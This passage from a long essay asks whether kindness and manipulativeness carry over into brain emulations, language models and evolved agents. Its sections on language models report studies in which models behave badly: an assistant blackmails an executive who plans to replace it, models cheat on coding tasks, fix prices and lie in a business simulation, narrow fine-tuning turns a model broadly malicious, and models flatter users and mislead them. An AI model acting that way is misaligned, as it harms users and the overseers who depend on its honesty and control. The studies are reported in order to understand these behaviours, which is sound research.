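where *L* and *R* are the strengths of the odour on each side. The brain supplies *V*, or valence, the balance between output neurons that favour approaching a smell and those that favour avoiding it. If *V* is positive, the fly turns towards the stronger smell. It averaged 1.41 in the intact network and 0.11 in the rewired one.

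When Minnick and colleagues fixed *V* at 1.44 in a smaller arena, the rewired fly reached an average of 2.55 out of 3 sources, compared with 0.10 before. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt their setup and found much the same. With *V* fixed at 1, the fly reached 23.5 of the 32 sources with the intact network and 22.9 with the scrambled one. With the odour rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. The rebuilt version wasn't an exact replica, since it scored lower than the original even with everything intact.

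Valence, which determines whether a smell attracts or repels the fly, is the closest thing to a motive in any of these simulations. The network computes it through several layers of copied wiring, but the researchers decided which neurons count towards it and how it affects the legs.

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female connectomes without that rule to see what each would do by itself. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. Their legs resisted when something pushed a joint, and this held in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors. Neither fly could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without added controllers.

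Scrambling the partners within each type of neuron left the feeding response intact, whereas scrambling the synapse counts almost abolished it. The response therefore seems to depend more on the strength of connections between cell types than on every exact connection. A fly's feeding response is very different from a person's temperament, but if human brains work similarly, a copy could tolerate many misplaced connections and still go wrong because the scanner misjudged their strength. This fits the concern about systematic errors raised by drug effects on character.

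### Connections that never change

Most of these models have fixed connections. A connectome records the brain's wiring at the moment it was preserved, but not how that wiring changes. To let a model learn, researchers have to add rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on how much their connections can change, from completely static networks to full growth and pruning, and separately on whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. No model scores highly on all their scales.

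Without such rules, a copy could have someone's character only as it was on the day of the scan. A woman might be curt with new colleagues but grow fond of them over a winter. A copy with fixed connections, made in her first week, would still be curt in spring. It might remember a kind remark for as long as the remark kept some of its neurons active, but the remark would have no lasting effect. A fixed copy would also be worse at manipulating people, because a liar has to remember what he told each person. A copy of a very manipulative man might therefore seem harmless mainly because it could not keep track of its lies.

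Minnick and colleagues tried adding one learning rule to their fly. In real flies, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a region that learns about smells, when a smell comes with something unpleasant. A simplified version of the rule is

Δ*w* = −*η* × *d* × *e*,

where Δ*w* is the change in a synapse's strength, *η* the learning rate, *d* the punishment signal, and *e* a measure of how recently the cell sending the signal was active. If no smell is present, *e* should be close to zero and the punishment should teach the fly nothing about smells.

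After training, the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of 20 flies reached an odour source that all of them had reached before. This did not show that the flies had learned to associate the smell with the punishment, because flies punished without the smell came to avoid it too. About two thirds of the relevant cells in the model fired even without a smell, so *e* was never near zero. The researchers then cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, which left about 4 per cent of those cells active without a smell. After that, flies punished without the smell still approached the odour source, and flies punished with it stayed away.

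The faulty network found nearly all the food before the training, so a test of its behaviour on the first day would have missed the fault. A copy of a human with a comparable fault might seem exactly like the original until one person cheated it, and then distrust people who had nothing to do with the cheating.

The researchers also had to supply the punishment signal, because the network didn't produce its own. In Byrnes's terms, they did part of the steering subsystem's job. An emulation of a person would need to determine for itself what was rewarding or painful, and a mistake in doing so would gradually change its motives even if every learning rule were correct.

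### From flies to mice and people

The gap between a fly and a person is mostly one of scale and missing data.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About ten complete connectomes | Movement towards an attractant |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 with the nerve cord | Complete maps from a male and a female | Feeding and grooming responses, reflexes; walking only with added controllers |
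| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | Networks of roughly human size with simplified cells and no individual's wiring |

The human sample is roughly a millionth of the brain and contains about 16,000 neurons, only 104 of which people have fully proofread. Human-scale simulations test whether computers can handle that many neurons at once. They can't show anything about a particular person's character because they don't model that person's brain.

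In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading the map by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has already fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software makes far fewer errors, which could bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging.

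Storing the images is another problem. Images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, which is a million terabytes, and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times as much. The best compression methods shrink this data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes for one person. Running a simplified mouse brain should be easier. A single modern chip could do the arithmetic fast enough, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and such chips have less than a third of a terabyte. In March 2026, Eon announced plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

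Recording neural activity may limit emulation more than imaging does. Scientists can take as many years as they need to image preserved tissue, but they have to record activity while the brain is alive, and physical constraints may prevent them from ever recording every neuron in a large brain. If so, an emulation of a person would depend on inferring what neurons do from how they look.

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists on whether memories could be extracted from a brain's structure. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, though they didn't agree on which finer details matter. Their median estimate of the chance of extracting memories from preserved structure alone was about 40 per cent, and their estimate for building a working emulation from a preserved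 brain was similar.

These are opinions about something nobody has done, and they concern memory more than character. A copy could preserve one without the other. People with severe amnesia often remain recognisably themselves, so some of a person's kindness might survive in a copy that had lost her memories. But if Byrnes is right that sympathy starts in small innate circuits, the chemical signals those circuits use may matter a great deal, and electron microscopes record them poorly. A copy could then remember everything its original did for other people but no longer care about helping them.

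In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that optimism about whole-brain emulation may be misplaced, and that emulation is no more promising than other remote routes to superintelligence. He grants that computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, makes emulation look possible in principle, and that large connectome projects make it look practical.

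Computationalism implies that a copy that performs the same computation as a brain would think like that brain, but it doesn't identify which physical details carry out the computation. Connectome projects record the details that microscopes can show, which may not be the ones that carry out the computation. In real flies, for example, the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off drives the jumping muscle partly through direct electrical junctions, which the connectome leaves out. Minnick and colleagues found that the signal didn't get through in their simulation until they added a connection by hand. They knew to add it because biologists had already studied that escape pathway in living flies, but nobody has a comparable list of what to add to reproduce human sympathy.

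Mandelbaum also gives some reasons to favour a biological theory of consciousness. If such a theory is right, an emulation might feel nothing when it comforts someone. That matters for whether we should call it kind, but doesn't settle whether it would still give up its own time to help.

### How to test for a copied motive

Mice and rats are probably the first animals in which researchers could test whether something like kindness carries over. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that many rats learn to open a door to free a trapped cagemate, though some never do. Suppose researchers pick ten pairs of rats, each with one that reliably frees its cagemate and one that doesn't, and emulate all 20. Someone who knows nothing about the originals then watches the emulations and guesses which rat in each pair was the helper. Random guessing would get nine or more of the ten pairs right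 only about 1 per cent of the time.

The sphinx and the odour rule both affect how to set up this experiment. The engineers would need to set the links between brain and body beforehand, use the same links for every rat, and avoid training any part of the simulation on helping. The best comparison would be with another healthy rat's brain. A scrambled brain fails at almost everything, as Minnick's rewired flies did, so its failure to open a door would reveal little about kindness. Scan quality would also have to be unrelated to the rats' temperaments. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the male fly prepared to take off when a dark disc loomed towards it, and the female never did. Part of the female's visual system was missing from the data, so this difference may not reflect timidity.

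Even ten correct answers would only show that the behaviour had carried over. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats open the door because they want company, not to help. Researchers could separate the two motives by having the door release the trapped rat into a different cage, where its rescuer can't join it. A rat that wanted company should gradually stop opening the door, while one that wanted to end the other's distress should continue. An emulation with the same motive as its original should make the same choice. It would also have to be able to learn, because an emulation with fixed connections might keep opening the door out of habit.

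Scanning kills the animal, so researchers would have to test the originals first and withhold some results from the people building the emulations. But a rat that had practised on both doors would pass its habits on to its copy, so the last test should be one the original never faced, such as a cagemate struggling in water rather than caught in a trap. If the copies of rats that had kept opening the door for no reward also pulled the cagemate out of the water, and the copies of the others didn't, a shared motive would be the most likely explanation.

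Manipulativeness is harder to test in rats, but some birds do something similar. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that scrub jays that had stolen food from other birds later moved their own food if another jay had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen didn't do this. If researchers could emulate one bird of each kind, only the copy of the former thief should move its food after being watched hiding it.

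## Experiments and observations on systems trained on human writing

Researchers can test whether human traits reach a machine through writing alone by training a language model, changing some of the text it learns from, and training it again. Nobody can yet rebuild a person's brain with one trait altered for comparison. Quite a lot seems to carry over from the writing, but it is harder to tell what, because a model that writes kindly might want to help, might be acting out a kind character, or might only know how kind people write.

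### How predicting text produces characters

Pre-training repeatedly adjusts a language model to make the right next word more likely. Knowing grammar and facts improves the model's predictions, and when a document is about people, working out what they believe and want improves them too. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model after pre-training alone). Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David is hiding, and this ability is much of what manipulating someone requires.

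A base model doesn't favour David or Linda. It will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a friend's, and its guess about the next phrase depends on who seems to be writing. In idealised form,

P(*w*) = Σ P(*c*) × P(*w* | *c*),

where *w* is the next phrase, *c* is a character who might be writing, P(*c*) is how likely that character is given the text so far, and the sum runs over all the characters. Suppose a letter of condolence has a 70 per cent chance of coming from a friend and a 30 per cent chance of coming from a swindler. A friend would ask for the widow's bank details 1 per cent of the time and a swindler 40 per cent of the time, so the request has a probability of about 13 per cent. If the next line does ask for them, the chance that the writer is a swindler jumps to 94 per cent, and the model should expect more lies in the following paragraph. Real models don't contain a tidy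 list of characters, but they do something similar.

On the persona account, post-training works the same way. Developers show the model conversations and reinforce the Assistant's better replies, and each reply is evidence about the Assistant's character. If a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions secret and trains it to say it doesn't know them, Marks and colleagues expect it to become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say it can't reveal them would keep the instructions secret without encouraging it to lie.

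*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on this account, describes the model as a simulator rather than a mind, and the Assistant as a "privileged persona" among the many characters the model could still play.

### Changing what the text says about AI

Because the Assistant is an AI, a model might base the Assistant's behavior on stories about AI. Marks and colleagues tested this informally by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard goal in thought experiments about AI takeover. Nothing in its later training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from the text it was trained on earlier.

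For an experiment reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model read ordinary web text. Another read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of malevolent non-human minds. The other two read ordinary text plus millions of machine-written articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the texts added for one of these models and well in those added for the other.

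The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would extend to situations unlike those in the documents.

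| Training text | Bad choices where documents covered similar dilemmas | Bad choices on the other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AI had a large effect, which extended to dilemmas the stories hadn't covered. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model behave worse is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would choose badly half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent could partly reflect small models that hadn't learned a consistent pattern of AI behaviour. The stories about bad AI also made no difference on dilemmas they hadn't covered.

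All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on the bad stories ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

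The filter left human liars and bullies in the text, and the filtered model still made bad choices on 22 to 31 per cent of the dilemmas. Some of those choices may come from human examples, but this experiment can't distinguish them from guesses. It also measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which is good evidence about the character the model has learned but much weaker evidence about what it wants, if it wants anything.

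### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already finished post-training, a little further training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or dangerous, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and gave a bored user dangerous advice about sleeping pills. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6 per cent.

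In the most informative comparison, the flawed code stayed the same, but the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flaws without becoming malicious elsewhere. This suggests that the model learns what sort of person writes such code, since the reason for writing it shouldn't matter if the flawed code did the damage by itself. Developers now use this technique deliberately and call it inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying.

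Others have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models, and that one very small added component is enough to cause it. The same paper distinguishes it from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests but give malevolent answers to open-ended questions about power or society.

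Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change is uneven, with some questions bringing out far worse answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activity on them before the narrow training. This fits the idea that the narrow training draws on something already in the model. OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. The pattern of activity that did most to control the bad behaviour also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, which would be surprising if the model had acquired a new and deeply rooted set of goals.

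A commenter on the forum version of Marks and colleagues' post objected that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly taught, so a model that learned to imitate them should have stayed well-meaning. The author replied that the examples looked blatant or even malicious, with flaws inserted for no apparent reason. The commenter answered that plenty of lazy programmers write such code, and some open their files to everyone to get rid of an error message. The author estimated that around a sixth of the examples opened files to everyone without being asked.

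The base rate matters less if the model treats all 6,000 examples as the work of one person. Suppose only one writer of insecure code in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious writer is 0.2 per cent more likely than a careless one to produce each example. If the examples count as independent evidence, the odds of malice rise by a factor of 1.002⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 160,000, and malice becomes the better explanation by roughly 160 to 1. If careless writers were slightly more likely to produce each example, carelessness would become overwhelmingly likely instead, so the outcome depends on details that nobody had measured beforehand. Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers found the real ones very surprising. The commenter is right that the persona account needs more predictions made in advance.

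Another result fits the account less well. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they trained a second model on the lists, it named owls as its favourite animal far more often. This worked when both models came from the same base model and generally failed when they didn't. No reader could infer a preference for owls from the numbers, so the trait passed through some peculiarity of the shared network rather than the meaning of the text. As more training text comes from machines, traits that no human writing suggests could spread between related models.

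### Traits and emotions inside the network

If a model has learned characters, their traits should correspond to something in its internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for three of them, namely evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and a tendency to make things up. For each trait they told a model to display it in some replies and its opposite in others. The persona vector is the difference between the average activity in each case:

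*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it),

where *h* is a long list of numbers describing the network's activity at one layer. Researchers can then add a multiple of this vector while the model is writing, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, with no retraining. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* compares these patterns loosely to parts of the brain.

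Chen's team also found, in two small open models, that the further a round of training moved the activity along a trait's vector, the more the finished model displayed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The "evil" vector breaks down into narrower components, one of which corresponds to psychological manipulation and is active on examples of it in ordinary text.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions had already formed in the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22 per cent of its pre-training, and that they could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the directions. A polite assistant therefore still has what it needs to play a malicious character.

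The most detailed study of emotions is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary, since their activity changes when a user's reported dose of a painkiller goes from safe to dangerous and the rest of the wording stays the same.

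The team then tested whether the vectors affect decisions. In one simulation, the Assistant handles a company's email and learns that an executive who wants to replace it is having an affair. The Assistant blackmailed him in 72 per cent of trials when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" vector, and in none when they added "calm" instead. Strong anger made the Assistant worse at blackmail, because it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness increased blackmail and left the Assistant with few moral reservations, a little like people whose brain damage leaves them less troubled by hurting others.

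The results were much the same for programming tasks that no honest solution could satisfy. The Assistant cheated about 5 per cent of the time with desperation turned down and 70 per cent with it turned up. In some of the cases where it cheated with desperation turned up, its prose was calm and professional and showed no emotion, so these patterns do more than supply emotional words.

Results for the "loving" vector suggest that kindness and manipulation are not simply opposites. The vector was active when people told the model about a dead dog or a child's first steps. When a frightened user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, turning the vector up made the Assistant tell the user that they had a gift, while turning it down produced a blunter and more accurate reply. The emulated receptionist who told comforting lies would have had the same problem.

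Most of this machinery seems to come from pre-training. The same emotion vectors were active to similar degrees in the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Post-training mainly made the model's reactions gloomier and less excitable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can detect emotion as accurately from the activity of base models as from that of instruction-trained models.

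Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity specific to the Assistant's emotions, whereas a person's fear is their own and can last for hours. The same vector responds to fear in a user, a fictional sailor or the Assistant, though the model can use earlier text to work out who was feeling what. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. Bostrom suggests that a motive should be integrated with decisions, and their results are better evidence of that than fluent talk about caring would be.

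Interpretability research may also make the persona account look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that researchers may recognise patterns inherited from pre-training more easily than patterns that post-training creates from scratch. Studies have found some features that exist only in post-trained models, such as features for refusing requests.

### A model trained on people's choices

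Written accounts of behaviour are selective, since people leave out dull decisions and make embarrassing ones look better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues instead used records of what people did in experiments. They took a Llama model already trained on general text and trained it further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as text. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well on types of task it hadn't been trained on, including moral decisions and economic games.

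Critics question whether Centaur captures how people think or only what they tend to choose. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, when most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, and Centaur often kept giving the answers that suited the original task. Someone who understood the new instruction would have followed it. Centaur may have learned to predict the usual answers from patterns in its training data without learning any of the reasoning behind them.

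Centaur's makers can reply that good predictions are useful even if the mechanism is wrong. They used the model to find predictable choices that an existing theory missed, and then improved the theory. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a modest view of what the model has inherited. The memory test seems especially damaging to the stronger view, because a model of human memory should reproduce forgetting too.

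Predicting kindness is fairly easy to distinguish from being kind. If Centaur predicts that a player will share money with a stranger, it gives nothing up itself, and it would predict a selfish player's choice in the same way. A manipulator could use such a model to find out which appeal would work on whom.

### Compassion, persuasion and flattery

Language models can seem kinder than people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies written by people or by GPT-4. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which were which. In one experiment the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and participants still rated the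 AI's replies higher.

The participants were judging replies to somebody else, so the study doesn't show what would comfort a person in trouble. It also compared writing with writing, whereas crisis responders mostly work by listening and can send help. Inferring a motive from the replies is a larger problem, because a language model gives up nothing to write compassionately. Lockwood and colleagues measured kindness by how hard people would squeeze a handle to earn money for a stranger. A model doesn't get tired or lose free time, so we can't tell from its warm words how much it would sacrifice.

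Models are also very persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was better than champion debaters at changing people's minds, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The team's earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests where some of this ability comes from. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

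A good argument can persuade people without manipulating them, but packing a conversation with dubious facts is closer to manipulation. Because the researchers had told the models to persuade, the experiments show an ability that anyone giving the instructions can use. They don't establish that the models have a tendency to persuade people without being told to.

Flattery is more revealing because users seldom ask for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its replies as better.

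In a related paper, *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng's team gave models the two sides of moral conflicts separately. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong.

A model that only imitated people should flatter about as often as they do, so something else must explain why models flatter more. Post-training may select an unusually agreeable character, since books and forums contain plenty of yes-men. People may also prefer flattering replies, in which case training on their ratings rewards flattery directly. Cheng's team found this preference in the data that developers use for such training. Both explanations could be true, because training on ratings could be what selects the agreeable character.

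Some of this flattery may still come from imitating human writing. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions even before any training on human ratings. A useful experiment would ask a base model, playing an ordinary adviser, and its finished version for advice about the same quarrels. If the finished version flattered much more, later training would explain the difference.

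### Whether an acted character can have motives

A language model might have acquired preferences of its own even though it isn't a copy of a brain. In an experiment that bears on this, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result of the toss, and the model has to continue the user's words.

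The post-trained model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. A similar bias appeared across many pairs of tasks, whereas the base model usually gave each result about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own lines, which wouldn't happen if the model expressed those preferences only when writing as the Assistant.

This result could mean that the whole model has adopted the Assistant's preferences, that it has learned to predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to every character it plays. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations, but they count it as evidence against the view that a finished model is still purely a predictor of text.

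There is little evidence so far that the model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask, as some people suspect. They often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a many-eyed monster from horror fiction. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a programmer's file and produced more of the file. An agent with secret plans might be expected to do something other than continue the file.

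A model could deceive users without playing a deceitful character or having hidden aims of its own. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice and have her lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up, and Bob's denial would be sincere. The user is misled either way, but a search for dishonest intentions would find them only in Alice.

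If the character is stable enough, someone who only ever deals with the Assistant has little reason to care whether its kindness belongs to the model or to the role. But Anthropic's researchers have found that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant-like state and make it behave less like the Assistant. People in distress have such conversations, so the character may be least dependable for the users who rely on it most.

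The goal a model is given can also conflict with the role it is playing. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing the ruthless trader that the instruction suggested, or it may have worked out that lying would increase profits. To tell which, researchers could describe the business as a family bakery known for its honesty while keeping the profits from lying the same. If the model had been playing a ruthless trader, it should lie less in this version.

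*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona account is roughly true of current systems but argues that it will stop being reassuring. A friendly assistant in a robot body wouldn't kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine, because the character would neither suggest the idea nor accept it. But the training that makes models better at hard problems strengthens whatever leads to right answers. If that training produced abilities no human has, the model would have no real examples of a decent mind using them, and its values might not develop as a person's would.

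In the comments on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one reader expected a model to keep the traits its developers had encouraged as it became more capable. The same reader worried that rewarding relentless concentration might make a model act like the relentless machines of fiction, and suggested adding stories about determined AI systems that do good. Another pointed to the benevolent superintelligences in Iain M. Banks's novels. The post's author replied that Banks was a human writing about superintelligence, so his books can't contain the thoughts of a real one. This seems right about a superintelligence's abilities, but Tice's stories about good AI were also invented, and they still changed how models behaved in situations the stories hadn't described.

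Marks and colleagues report that the persona account didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they think it could become one. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a way to check. If post-training mostly selects an existing character, a base model's answers should explain much of what the finished model does. Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new generation. If base models became steadily worse guides to their finished versions, later training would be adding something the models hadn't learned from text.

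## Experiments in which optimisation produced deception or altruism

Language models are trained on so many examples of human deception and altruism that their behaviour can't easily show whether either can arise without human examples. Programs that learned without any such examples are a better test. Some learned to deceive and others to help, depending on what their training or simulated evolution rewarded.

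### Bluffing without human examples

In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain how it learned. It began by playing at random against copies of itself, and its training included no hands played by people. After each practice hand, the program went back over one player's decisions and worked out what the alternatives would have won. In simplified form, it kept a running total for each action *a*, called regret:

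new *R*(*a*) = old *R*(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − *v*,

where *v*(*a*) is what that action would have won and *v* is what the player's current strategy won on average. The program then chose actions with higher regret more often.

This is enough to produce bluffing, although nothing in the calculation refers to fooling anyone. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player with a worthless hand gives up, winning nothing. If the opponent folds to a $100 bet 70 per cent of the time, betting would have won 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100, or $40 on average. The regret for betting goes up by 40, so the program bets more often with worthless hands.

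The opponent is also learning and will start to call more of these bets. A caller risks $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. A player who bluffs more often than that should expect to be called every time. But if a player never bluffs, opponents will fold whenever that player bets big, as Facebook (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, points out. Pluribus therefore works out what it would do with every hand it might be holding before it plays the one it has.

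Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, took turns playing against the poker program Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, which is a very high rate against players this good. Carnegie Mellon University showed it winning one hand with a huge bluff. It also often opened a round of betting after calling in the previous one, which poker players traditionally consider a mistake.

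Pluribus is good evidence that deceptive behaviour can arise without human examples to copy. But people chose to train it on poker, a game in which bluffing is profitable and all the players have agreed to it. Poker also gives players almost no opportunity to help one another, so it can't show whether a program like this would learn to help others.

### Robots that stopped signalling near food

Deception can also evolve without game rules that encourage it. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in a three-metre-square arena. Food and poison, both glowing red, lay towards opposite corners, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could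 also flash a blue light that the others could see.

Each robot had a tiny neural network, and 33 "genes" set the strengths of its 33 connections. The genes began as random numbers. In each of 500 generations, the best-scoring fifth of the 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation, with some mutations. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times.

In the control version, the robots flashed at random half the time and this couldn't change. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more of the blue light came from around the food, and other robots evolved to head towards it. The researchers measured how much the light gave away as

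*I* = 1 − *H*/*H*ₘₐₓ,

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the food's direction once a robot has seen where the blue light is brightest. If the light is useless as a clue, *I* is 0, and if it always settles the direction, *I* is 1.

Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others could get less food. When the researchers let flashing evolve too, *I* rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply, because robots that flashed less near food got more food. In the last ten generations, robots flashed near food about 13 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent at the start, and 61.5 per cent of them never flashed there.

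About 11 per cent of the robots were still flashing more than half the time near food at the end of the experiment. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots responded to it less, so flashing near food did a robot less harm and the selection pressure against it weakened.

These robots withheld information but didn't actively lie. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on studying animal behaviour with artificial agents, cites an earlier experiment from the same group in which deceptive strategies also emerged. It concludes that behaviour can work as deception even in very simple systems. Similarly, in an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, living bacteria that cooperate through chemical signals produced less of the signal as their relatedness fell.

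### Hamilton's rule and the evolution of sharing

Relatedness also affects whether robots evolve to help. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours a costly act of helping when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the act costs the helper in reproductive success, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely related they are compared with the population average. Helping can spread even though it harms the helper, because the recipient may carry the same genes for helping.

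Biologists can seldom measure *b* and *c* in animals. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) set them directly in simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food to a white wall. For each item delivered, a robot either kept a reward of *c* or gave it up so that the other seven shared *b* equally. The researchers used clones to control relatedness, *r*. In a group with two sets of three clones and one set of two, six robots have two clones among their seven companions and the other two have one. The average share of companions that are clones is (6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7)/8, which gives an *r* of about 0.25.

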